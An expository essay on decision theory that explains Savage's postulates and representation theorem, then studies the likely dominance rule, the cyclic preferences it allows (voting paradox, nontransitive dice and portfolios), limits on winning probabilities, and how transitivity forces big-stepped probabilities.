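# Likely dominance, cyclic preferences, and whether coherence arguments need an expected-utility representation

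## States, acts and Savage's axioms

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that has preferences and acts on them) should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The orthodox answer is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world may be and a numerical utility to each possible result, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Some rules require far less than these probabilities and utilities. The best known of them, likely dominance, ranks one option above another if it is more likely to turn out better, but an agent that follows it can prefer f to g, g to h and h to f. Whether such preferences are a mistake, and whether the standard arguments for expected utility apply to an agent that has them, depends on what those arguments assume.

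Many of the assumptions go back to *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first edition 1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage. He stated conditions on preference and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as expected utility theory prescribes.

### States, outcomes and acts

Savage's own illustration is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it.

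| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Each column of the table is a state, which is one way the world may be, specified in every respect that matters to the choice. Exactly one state is the true one. An event is a set of states. The entries in the table are outcomes (Savage calls them "consequences"), and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

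The scheme can also handle more complicated versions of the example. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage splits the two states into four. If a spoiled omelet would force a new decision about breakfast, he replaces "break it into the bowl" with several acts, one of which is to break it into the bowl and have toast if that goes wrong. An act can therefore be a whole plan. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to extend this to one plan for an entire life, and he meant the theory for small worlds constructed for the problem at hand.

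The axioms also require acts that nobody could perform. For acts f and g and an event A, the mixed act fAg is "f if A occurs, otherwise g". Let A be the event that the egg is good, f the act of breaking it into the bowl, and g the act of throwing it away. Then fAg yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet with no good egg wasted if it is rotten. To perform fAg, a cook would have to know whether the egg was good before breaking it or throwing it away. An outcome x also stands for the constant act that yields x in every state, so xAy is a bet that yields x if A occurs and y otherwise.

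Savage's theory assumes preferences over all of these acts. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object that the constant acts require the cook to rank a good six-egg omelet made from five good eggs and a rotten one. They prove that the theory needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, as long as each act has finitely many possible outcomes.

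### Preference, and four ways for it to hang together

Weak preference, f ≽ g, means that the agent finds f at least as good as g. Strict preference, f ≻ g, means that f ≽ g holds and g ≽ f does not. Indifference, f ∼ g, means that f ≽ g and g ≽ f both hold. Savage distrusted introspection, so he wanted to identify preferences from choices. A person who prefers f to g chooses f when these are the only options. Indifference is harder to detect this way, so he proposed adding a tiny bonus to one of the two acts and checking whether it determines the choice. He admitted that this test partly begs the question, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

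Four conditions on preference are easily confused. Completeness means that for any two acts, f ≽ g or g ≽ f. Transitivity means that if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. Quasi-transitivity requires only strict preference to be transitive, and acyclicity requires only that no chain of strict preferences returns to its start. Three options, a, b and c, are enough to show how the conditions differ.

| Preferences | Complete | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Acyclic |
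|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ≻ c | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a ≻ b, c comparable to neither | no | yes | yes | yes |
| a ∼ b, b ∼ c, a ≻ c | yes | no | yes | yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ∼ c | yes | no | no | yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | yes | no | no | no |

Preferences that are both complete and transitive, as in the first row, form a weak order. The second row fits someone who would rather see two more people learn to read than one, but cannot say how either compares with two more people living to sixty. The third row fits someone drinking three cups of coffee, each a little sweeter than the last, who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups but can between the first and the third. The fourth row fits a drinker who does taste the difference between neighbouring cups but, oddly, has no preference between the first and the third.

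The last row is a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a similar case, in which someone compares one pair of cars by speed, the next by safety and the last by beauty. Larry Temkin and others see no reason why transitivity should hold there. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", and that if the comparison changes how the agent sees a car, the description of the option should include that change.

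A more practical objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of choices in which an agent follows its preferences and ends up with less than it could have had for certain. An agent that starts with a and has the preferences in the last row will swap a for c, then c for b, and then pay a small fee to swap b for a. It ends up with a again, minus the fee.

### The six postulates

Savage's postulates concern an agent's preferences over acts. We write S for the set of all states. One of the postulates uses null events, which the agent in effect treats as impossible. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event.

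- P1, ordering. Preference is a weak order: ≽ is complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle. Where two acts have the same outcomes, it does not matter what those outcomes are: fAh ≽ gAh if and only if fAk ≽ gAk.
- P3, monotonicity. A better outcome stays better whichever event it is tied to: if A is not null, xAf ≽ yAf if and only if x ≽ y.
- P4, independence of beliefs from tastes. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes: if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.
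- P5, nontriviality. The agent is not indifferent to everything: x ≻ y for some outcomes x and y.
- P6, event continuity. If f ≻ g, then for any outcome x there is a way to cut S into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ, each so small that putting x there in either act does not disturb the preference: xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i.

Savage supports his second postulate with an everyday example, quoted in *The Sure Thing Principle* (2022). A businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He concludes that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he should buy, even though he does not know who will win.

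Let f be buying, g not buying, and A a Republican victory. P2 makes the preference between fAh and gAh the same for every h, so we can speak of preferring f to g given A. With h = f, the businessman's first answer gives f ≽ gAf. His second answer, that he would also buy given a Democratic victory, gives gAf ≽ g. Transitivity then gives f ≽ g.

Of the six axioms, P2 has drawn the most criticism. The classic counterexample comes from Maurice Allais in the 1950s. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. In the second choice, both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, and the other payoffs don't change. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. This pattern violates P2 because the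 options in each choice differ only on tickets 1 to 34, and the payoffs on those tickets are the same in both choices.

The postulate also makes sense only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which state is true. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to eighty" as a state, since quitting makes it more likely.

Statewise dominance is closely related to P3 and requires no probabilities. One act statewise dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in some. If the cook would rather lose an egg than wash a saucer, throwing the egg away dominates breaking it into the saucer, because it is better whether the egg is good or rotten. On a finite set of states, P1 and P3 guarantee that an agent never prefers a dominated act. Replacing the dominated act's outcomes with those of the dominating act, one state at a time, never makes the act worse, so by transitivity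 the agent weakly prefers the dominating act. The preference is strict if the dominating act does better in some state that is not null.

### From bets to a ranking of events

Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage used this observation to define A as at least as likely as B, written A ≽ B, when the agent weakly prefers xAy to xBy for outcomes with x ≻ y. P5 ensures that such a pair of outcomes exists, and P4 ensures that the ranking of A and B doesn't depend on which pair is used.

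The result is a comparative probability, often called a "qualitative probability" in the literature. This is a complete and transitive ranking of events on which no event is less likely than the impossible event ∅, and S is more likely than ∅. The ranking of two events must also stay the same when the same disjoint event is added to both, so if C overlaps neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C.

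Completeness and transitivity follow from P1. The condition on disjoint events follows from P2. The bets xAy and xBy both pay y on C. Changing that common payment from y to x turns them into bets on A ∪ C and B ∪ C, and by P2 this cannot change the preference between them.

So far, events are only ranked by likelihood, without numbers. A three on a die ranks below an even number, but the ranking cannot show that a three is a third as likely.

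### The theorem

A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying given axioms can be described by a given formula. The simplest one concerns a finite set of options. One can assign numbers to the options so that a higher number always means a better option if and only if preferences over them form a weak order.

Savage's theorem delivers a good deal more. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P6. Then there is exactly one probability P on events, and a utility function u on outcomes, such that f ≽ g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g). For an act f that yields x₁ on E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on up to xₙ on Eₙ,

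EU(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ).

A seventh postulate extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, which play no part here.

The utility function u is unique up to scale and origin, meaning that any other utility function representing the same preferences has the form au + b, where a > 0. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam may be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. On both scales, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

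Savage uses P6 to turn the ranking of events into numerical probabilities. P6 allows S to be partitioned, for ever larger n, into n events that are nearly equally likely, in the sense that any r of them are together no more likely than any r + 1. The probability of an event is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of these n events needed to match its likelihood. With these probabilities, Savage could treat acts as lotteries and use the method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had devised for deriving utilities from preferences over lotteries.

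### Why the sixth postulate fails on a finite set of states

Let the states be the six faces of a fair die. Let f be a bet that pays x on a three and y otherwise, with x ≻ y, and let g pay y on every face. Then f ≻ g. P6 requires a partition of the six faces into events E₁, …, Eₙ such that f ≻ xEᵢy for every i, which means that each event must be less likely than a three. But one of the events contains the three and is therefore at least as likely as a three, so no partition satisfies P6.

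The argument works for any state that is not null, so the die need not be fair or have six faces. If the set of states is finite, P5 ensures that at least one of them is not null. (If every state were null, one could change the constant act y into the constant act x one state at a time, with indifference at each step.) P6 fails here because a single state cannot be split into less likely parts. It can hold only where every individual state is null and all the likelihood lies with infinite sets of states. The usual example is infinite sequences of coin tosses, since each further toss halves every event that the earlier tosses define.

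An agent with finitely many states can satisfy P1 to P5 and still fall outside the theorem. Expected utility may still describe the agent, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, give the example of n equally likely states and two outcomes, where P1 to P5 hold, P6 fails, and expected utility still fits. Gaifman and Liu observe that preferences over a finite set of events constrain the probabilities and utilities but usually don't determine them. If the cook would rather bet on the egg being good than on its being rotten, and has no other preferences between bets, every probability of a good egg above 1/2 and below 1 fits equally well. With five or more states, there are also comparative probabilities that no numerical probability fits.

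The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like many writers on the subject, classes P5 and P6 as structural axioms, because it would be strange to call an agent irrational just because its world has six states. Structural axioms make the set of states or acts rich enough for the proof, while postulates such as P1 are supposed to be requirements of rationality.

Abdellaoui and Wakker weaken the structural part by replacing P6 with two conditions. The first rules out infinitely many disjoint, equally likely, non-null events, which is no restriction on a finite state set. The second, solvability, requires that if a better outcome on an event B raises an act from worse than another act g to better than g, then the same improvement on some part of B makes the act exactly as good as g. Equally likely states satisfy solvability when there are only two outcomes. Three states with probabilities 0.4,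 0.35 and 0.25 do not, because a bet on the first state is better than a bet on the second, and no part of the first state is exactly as likely as the second. This version therefore covers some agents with finitely many states but excludes many ordinary ones.

The other remedy is to enlarge the set of states. Gaifman and Liu take a finite model that satisfies P1 to P5 and split its states repeatedly, as if adding the results of coin tosses to their descriptions, until they have an infinite model that also satisfies P6. Their one proviso is that some probability must already fit the original ranking of events. This is unavoidable, because a probability on the enlarged set would also assign numbers to the old events, and those numbers would fit the old ranking. The extension also adds preferences about coin tosses that the original agent may never have had.

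## The likely dominance rule and its cycles

Savage's cook could decide about the sixth egg without numbers. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl turns out better than breaking it into the saucer, since there is no saucer to wash. If it is rotten, the saucer turns out better. A cook who thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten can conclude that the bowl is more likely to turn out better, and choose it for that reason.

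A cook who reasons this way follows likely dominance. To state the rule exactly, let [f > g] be the event that f does better than g, meaning the set of states in which the agent prefers f's outcome to g's. Then

f ≽ g if and only if [f > g] ≽ [g > f],

where the ≽ between the two events compares their likelihood. The agent prefers f to g when [f > g] is more likely than [g > f], and is indifferent when the two events are equally likely.

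States in which the acts tie count for neither side. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, proposed a slightly different form of the rule, which compares the event that f does at least as well as g with the event that g does at least as well as f. The two versions agree if the ranking of events is a comparative probability, because the 1997 version only adds the event that the acts tie to both sides, and adding the same disjoint event to two events doesn't change how they rank.

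The rule respects statewise dominance. If f dominates g, then [g > f] is empty, so the agent never prefers g. The agent strictly prefers f unless [f > g] is no more likely than the impossible event.

### What the rule needs and what it ignores

To apply expected utility, the cook would also need a number for p, the probability that the egg is good, and a ratio between the gain from not washing a saucer and the loss from a ruined omelet. The bowl has the higher expected utility only if p times the gain exceeds (1 − p) times the loss. Dubois and colleagues point out that people often cannot supply either the probability or the ratio. They thought likely dominance would be the first rule to come to mind for someone who could only rank the events and rank the outcomes.

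Some other rules based on rankings need a common scale for likelihood and value. A cautious cook might disregard a bad outcome if it is unlikely enough, considering how bad it is. But then the cook must compare how unlikely a rotten egg is with how bad it would be to lose the omelet, which is an odd comparison. Likely dominance never compares a likelihood with a value. Fargier and Perny (1999) had this advantage in mind when they studied the rule in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, researchers in artificial intelligence also wanted simple rules that efficient algorithms could apply to less information than expected utility requires.

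The drawback of likely dominance is that it ignores the size of a gain or loss. It compares the outcomes in each state only by whether one is better than, worse than, or as good as the other. A cook who follows the rule therefore risks five eggs to avoid washing a saucer, even if the chance of a good egg is only 51 percent. Bouyssou and Pirlot, who fit likely dominance and expected utility into one general model, identify ignoring size as the main feature that sets likely dominance apart.

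### A cycle on three equally likely states

Suppose that there are three equally likely states and that the agent prefers larger payoffs to smaller ones.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| h | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Order, best first | f, g, h | h, f, g | g, h, f |

Act f does better than g in states 1 and 2, g does better than h in states 1 and 3, and h does better than f in states 2 and 3. Each pair of states has probability 2/3, so f ≻ g, g ≻ h and h ≻ f. This cycle violates the transitivity part of Savage's P1.

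Expected utility gives no reason for any of these preferences. Each act pays 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, so all three have the same expected utility, (u(1) + u(2) + u(3))/3, whatever the utilities are. Expected utility depends only on each act's own payoff distribution, while likely dominance also depends on which payoffs fall in the same state. Statisticians call the rule "statistical preference", and *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) likewise gives an example of two quantities with identical distributions, one of which is strictly preferred to the other.

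The states need not be equally likely. Let their probabilities be p₁, p₂ and p₃. Then:

- f ≻ g requires p₁ + p₂ > p₃, which means p₃ < 1/2.
- g ≻ h requires p₁ + p₃ > p₂, which means p₂ < 1/2.
- h ≻ f requires p₂ + p₃ > p₁, which means p₁ < 1/2.

The cycle therefore exists exactly when every state has probability below 1/2. An agent without numerical probabilities still has the cycle if it judges each state less likely than the other two together.

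No choice of payoffs produces a cycle on three states if one state has probability 1/2 or more. An act that does worse in that state can at best tie overall, so an act is strictly preferred to another only if it does at least as well there. In a cycle, each act would therefore do at least as well in that state as the next, so all the acts would do equally well there and the state would not affect any comparison. The same reasoning then eliminates the more likely of the two remaining states. Every act in the cycle would have to do better than the next in the last state, which is impossible.

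With unequal probabilities, likely dominance can disagree with expected utility more sharply. If the three states have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the agent still prefers h to f, because h pays more than f with probability 0.6. But f has a 0.4 chance of paying 3, against 0.35 for h, and a 0.75 chance of paying at least 2, against 0.6 for h. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers larger payoffs must therefore prefer f, regardless of how much more they value 3 than 2, or 2 than 1.

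### Six states and unequal payoffs

Dubois and colleagues illustrated the cycle with a larger table whose payoffs differ widely. Here each state has its own row, and the last row adds the expected payoffs.

| State | Probability | f | g | h | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 | f, g, h |
| s₂ | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 | f, h, g |
| s₃ | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 | g, f, h |
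| s₄ | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 | h, f, g |
| s₅ | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 | h, g, f |
| s₆ | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 | g, h, f |
| Expected payoff | | 80/9 | 85/9 | −10/9 | |

Act f does better than g in s₁, s₂ and s₄, g does better than h in s₁, s₃ and s₆, and h does better than f in s₄, s₅ and s₆. Each event has probability 5/9, so the agent again prefers f to g, g to h and h to f.

The six states cover all six possible orders of the three acts. The three states with probability 2/9 have the same orders as the states of the smaller example and would produce the cycle on their own. The other three have the reverse orders, which favor the opposite cycle, but each has a probability of only 1/9. Each preference therefore holds with probability 5/9 instead of 2/3.

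If utility is proportional to payoff, an expected utility maximizer prefers g to f and f to h. The agent that follows likely dominance gives up 10 units of expected payoff when it takes h instead of f. Raising f's payoff in s₂ from 100 to a million would make this loss far larger, yet the agent would still prefer h, because f already does better in s₂ and the order there wouldn't change. As Dubois and colleagues note, the cycle doesn't depend on the particular figures, and any payoffs that keep the order within each state would produce it.

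### States as voters

Likely dominance is majority rule with states in place of voters. Each state counts as a vote for whichever act does better in it, weighted by the state's probability. The cycle is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hązła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) gives a version in which three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The three-state table has the same orders, with f, g and h for a, b and c. The six-state table corresponds to an election with nine voters.

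Results about elections therefore carry over to decisions. Hązła and colleagues consider a very large number of voters who each rank the candidates at random. With three candidates, the chance that one beats both others is about 91.2 percent, so the chance of a cycle is nearly 9 percent. The chance that one candidate beats all the others falls to about 51 percent with ten candidates and 26 percent with 27, and it approaches zero as the number of candidates grows. If there are three candidates and all the pairwise votes are almost tied, the chance of a cycle is about one in four. An agent has the same chances of preferring one act to all the others if there are many equally likely states and the acts fall in random order in each. Real decisions are not random in this way. For instance, if one act is best in most states, no other act can beat it.

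The comparison with voting also helps show what is questionable about the rule. Majority rule ignores how strongly each voter feels, but this is excusable because there is no agreed way to compare strength of feeling between people. An agent choosing between acts can compare outcomes across states, since it already ranks a payoff of 100 in s₂ above a payoff of 5 in s₁. Likely dominance ignores such comparisons, although in the three-state example they would show that the acts offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Still, comparing two acts within each state has a rationale. If f likely dominates g, an agent that takes f will, more likely than not, find afterwards that it chose the better of the two. In the three-state cycle, this is true of every preference.

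### Why two outcomes never give a cycle

The cycles so far involve at least three different outcomes, and this is no accident. Suppose that every act yields either x or y in each state, with x ≻ y. Every act is then a bet xAy on some event A. The bet xAy does better than xBy in the states that belong to A but not to B, and worse in those that belong to B but not to A. Likely dominance compares these two events. Adding the states that A and B share to both sides doesn't change the comparison, so

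xAy ≽ xBy if and only if A ≽ B.

When there are only two outcomes, the agent ranks bets just as it ranks the events on which they yield the better outcome. Comparative probability is transitive, so the agent's preferences among these bets cannot form a cycle. If a numerical probability fits the ranking of events, the rule also agrees with expected utility, because there is only one difference in value between outcomes and its size does not affect the ranking.

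The argument requires every act to have the same two possible outcomes. It fails if each act has two possible payoffs but they vary from act to act.

### Independent gambles

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) describes three investment portfolios with statistically independent returns. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B yields $3 million for certain. Portfolio C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A fund manager promises to reward a broker who picks the portfolio that does better over the year.

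In terms of Savage's framework, the portfolios are acts on four states, one for each combination of returns.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. But C beats A with probability 5/9, since C wins in every state except state 2. A broker choosing between two portfolios at a time does best to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

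This is the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, which the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described in 1959. Butler and Pogrebna recount that Steinhaus and Trybula applied it to the strength of steel bars. A bar drawn at random from batch A can have a better than even chance of being stronger than one from batch B, while a bar from B has a better than even chance of being stronger than one from C, and a bar from C has a better than even chance of being stronger than one from A.

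The three portfolios are independent, unlike f, g and h, which share the same states and have the same distribution of payoffs. Independent gambles with identical distributions always tie, because by symmetry each is equally likely to beat the other. A cycle of independent gambles therefore needs distributions of different shapes. Independence also rules out a preference like the one for h over f when the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, because if one independent gamble is at least as likely as another to exceed any given payoff, it is at least as likely to beat the other as to lose to it. A cycle among independent gambles can still disagree with expected utility. All three portfolios have an expected return of $3 million, and a risk-averse investor would always choose B.

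Statisticians disagreed in 1972 about whether it is reasonable to prefer the probable winner. Butler and Pogrebna cite John Pratt against it and Colin Blyth for it, and they side with Blyth. They argue that firms do reward employees for outperforming an alternative, and that theories assuming transitivity are stated without warning that they exclude such cases. But the broker's situation is a weaker counterexample to transitivity than it looks. The broker cares about the reward, so choosing A over B is a bet that A beats B, and choosing A over C is a bet that A beats C. These are different bets with the same two outcomes, reward or no reward, and preferences between such bets do not cycle. The cycle reappears only if one treats "A" as the same option in both choices. If the broker can pick from all three portfolios and must outperform both others, A wins with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and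 B with 2/9. So A is the best choice from the full set, even though C is better when only A and C are available.

The best-known form of the paradox uses dice. The statistician Bradley Efron invented a set of four, which Martin Gardner made popular in 1970. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, list their faces:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
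| B | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Die B beats die A, C beats B, D beats C and A beats D, each with probability 2/3. The owner of such a set can let an opponent choose a die first and then pick the one that beats it. Hązła and colleagues mention a report that Warren Buffett tried this on Bill Gates.

### How probable each win can be

For acts in general, an agent can't rule out cycles by preferring f to g only if f is very likely to do better. In *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, Usiskin (1964) showed that the smallest winning probability in a cycle of n options can be as large as (n − 1)/n, but no larger. It can't be larger because at most n − 1 of the n comparisons around the cycle can hold in any one state. If all n held, an act would do better than itself. The n probabilities therefore add up to at most n − 1, so the smallest is at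 most (n − 1)/n.

A cycle reaches this limit when there are n equally likely states and the order of the acts shifts by one place from each state to the next. Each act then does better than its successor in all states but one. The example with f, g and h has this form, and no cycle of three acts can have all its winning probabilities above 2/3. An agent that requires a probability above 0.9 can still have a cycle of eleven acts, each of which does better than the next with probability 10/11.

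Such a threshold can also leave an agent indifferent between two acts when one dominates the other. Bouyssou and Pirlot define likely dominance broadly enough to include rules with a margin, and they give an example with four equally likely states in which one act must lead another by more than one state to be strictly preferred. An agent following that rule is indifferent to an improvement in only one state.

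For independent gambles, the limits are lower. With three of them, the smallest winning probability is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A small change to the portfolios reaches this value. Let A yield $4 million with probability q instead of 2/3, and let C yield $2 million with probability q. Then A beats B with probability q, B beats C with probability q, and C beats A with probability 1 − q². Increasing q raises the first two probabilities and lowers the third, so the smallest is largest when q = 1 − q², which gives q ≈ 0.618.

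No other three independent gambles do better. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand state a condition due to Trybula for such cycles. If ties have probability zero, three independent quantities can beat one another in a cycle with probabilities x, y and z, all above 1/2 and x the smallest, exactly when x + yz ≤ 1. Since y and z are at least x, x + x² ≤ 1, so x can be no larger than about 0.618. The condition also implies that if A beats B and B beats C, each with probability above 1/√2 (about 0.71), then C cannot beat A more than half the time, which rules out a cycle. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio and the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristics Curve* (2023) derives this threshold for statistical comparisons, where the same kind of cycle occurs.

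For a cycle of n independent gambles, the limit is

1 − 1/(4 cos²(π/(n + 2))).

| Options in the cycle | Any acts | Independent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |
| As the number grows | approaches 1 | approaches 0.75 |

Efron's dice reach the limit for four dice. *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice* (Rooney, 2025) proves that, for every n, a cycle of n dice can be built in which each die beats the next with the same probability, and that this probability can be any fraction above 1/2 up to the limit for n. The limit is below 3/4 for every n, so an agent that requires a winning probability of at least 3/4 cannot have cyclic preferences among independent gambles, however many there are. It can still have them among acts that share the same states.

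Some families of gambles never produce a cycle. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) gives a short proof for independent quantities with normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The difference between two such quantities is also normal, and its mean is the difference between their means. A normal quantity is more likely to be positive than negative exactly when its mean is positive, so the quantity with the higher mean is more likely to be the larger of the two. Likely dominance therefore ranks these gambles by their means, as expected utility does when utility is proportional to payoff.

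## What Savage's axioms leave of the rule

Restricting gambles to those with normal distributions avoids cycles. Another approach is to allow every act and restrict how the agent ranks events. Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade (2002), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, asked which rankings of events keep likely dominance free of cycles on a finite set of states. They kept as many of Savage's postulates as they could and added one axiom, ordinal invariance, for agents that decide from rankings alone. Few rankings of events qualify, and an agent with one of them makes strange decisions.

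### Ordinal invariance

Ordinal invariance means preference between two acts depends only on which does better in each state. Suppose f′ does better than g′ in exactly the states where f does better than g, and worse in exactly the states where f does worse than g. Then f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽ g′. Fargier and Perny had introduced the axiom as "qualitative independence" in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*. They adapted it from voting theory, where a similar condition makes the collective ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two.

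Expected utility violates ordinal invariance. Take two equally likely states and four outcomes. Act f yields the best outcome in one state and the worst in the other, while g yields the second best and the third best. If the utilities of the outcomes are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, f has the higher expected utility, 0.6 against 0.5. If they are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, g has the higher expected utility, 0.5 against 0.4. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so an agent that satisfies ordinal invariance must have the same preference between f and g in both.

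One argument for ignoring such differences is that the numbers are often unreliable. Camacho and Pino Pérez, in *Dominance plausible rule and transitivity*, compare two acts on three states with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first yields utilities of 10, 36 and 60, and the second yields 20, 30 and 50. The first has the higher expected utility, 30.4 against 30. If the probabilities shift to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the second has the higher expected utility, 27.5 against 26.7. Likely dominance favors the first act both times, because it does better in the last two states. But an expected utility maximizer loses little by getting such a close choice wrong. A small shift in probabilities can also reverse likely dominance's preference when [f > g] and [g > f] are almost equally likely, and the acts may then differ enormously in value.

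Ordinal invariance determines the decision rule. Let A be the event [f > g] and B the event [g > f], and let x and y be any two outcomes with x ≻ y. The bets to compare are xAy and xBy.

| | States in A | States in B | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| f compared with g | f better | g better | tie |
| xAy | x | y | y |
| xBy | y | x | y |

The first bet does better than the second exactly where f does better than g, and worse exactly where f does worse. By ordinal invariance, f ≽ g if and only if xAy ≽ xBy. Under Savage's definition of "at least as likely", xAy ≽ xBy means A ≽ B, so f ≽ g if and only if A ≽ B, which is likely dominance. The argument doesn't assume that preferences over acts are complete or transitive. Fargier and Perny prove the result for any agent that can rank all outcomes, is indifferent between an act and itself, and satisfies Savage's P3.

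Under the same assumptions, ordinal invariance implies two more of his postulates. The sure-thing principle, P2, compares fAh with gAh and fAk with gAk. The acts in each pair tie outside A, and the two pairs have the same outcomes inside A, so the preference must be the same. P4 holds because the states in which xAy does better than xBy don't depend on which prizes x and y are, as long as x ≻ y. An agent that follows likely dominance can therefore satisfy P2 to P5 and conflicts only with P1.

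### How transitivity makes events negligible

The three acts of the earlier cycle also show what transitivity requires if we replace the three states with disjoint events A, B and C and assume that the acts agree outside these events.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| h | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Here f ≻ g if A ∪ B is more likely than C, g ≻ h if A ∪ C is more likely than B, and f ≻ h if A is more likely than B ∪ C. If strict preference is transitive, then for all disjoint events A, B and C:

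if A ∪ B ≻ C and A ∪ C ≻ B, then A ≻ B ∪ C.

This is the negligibility property. If A is more likely than B and more likely than C, both conditions hold, so A must be more likely than B and C together. The same reasoning extends to a fourth event, a fifth and so on, so if A is more likely than each of the others, it must be more likely than all of them combined.

Suppose Ann holds two of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 98 other people hold one each. Ann is more likely to win than any other person. If her preferences satisfy ordinal invariance and her strict preferences are transitive, she must consider herself more likely to win than the other 98 people together, even though her chance is 2 percent.

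The property follows from the transitivity of strict preference alone. It needs only three outcomes that the agent ranks one above another.

### Big-stepped probabilities

Savage's P1 also requires indifference to be transitive. Under the full axiom, the agent's ranking of events is a comparative probability, and the negligibility property becomes still more restrictive. Suppose A, B and C are disjoint, non-null events, and A is at least as likely as each of the other two. Then A ∪ B is strictly more likely than C, and A ∪ C is strictly more likely than B. By the negligibility property, A must therefore be more likely than B ∪ C.

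When the non-null states are ordered from most to least likely, the first must outweigh the next two together. By the same argument, with that pair as B and the fourth state as C, it also outweighs those two and the fourth together, and so on down the list. The second state must likewise outweigh all the states after it. A probability is called big-stepped if it has this structure, in which each state outweighs all less probable states together, except that the last two may tie.

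The probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 are big-stepped, since 4 exceeds 2 + 1 and 2 exceeds 1. If A, B and C are single states with these probabilities, f does better than g with probability 6/7, g does better than h with probability 5/7, and f does better than h with probability 4/7. The agent therefore prefers f to g, g to h and f to h, and the cycle disappears. Fargier and Perny use 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give the same preferences over all acts, because only how the states rank by probability matters when the probabilities are big-stepped.

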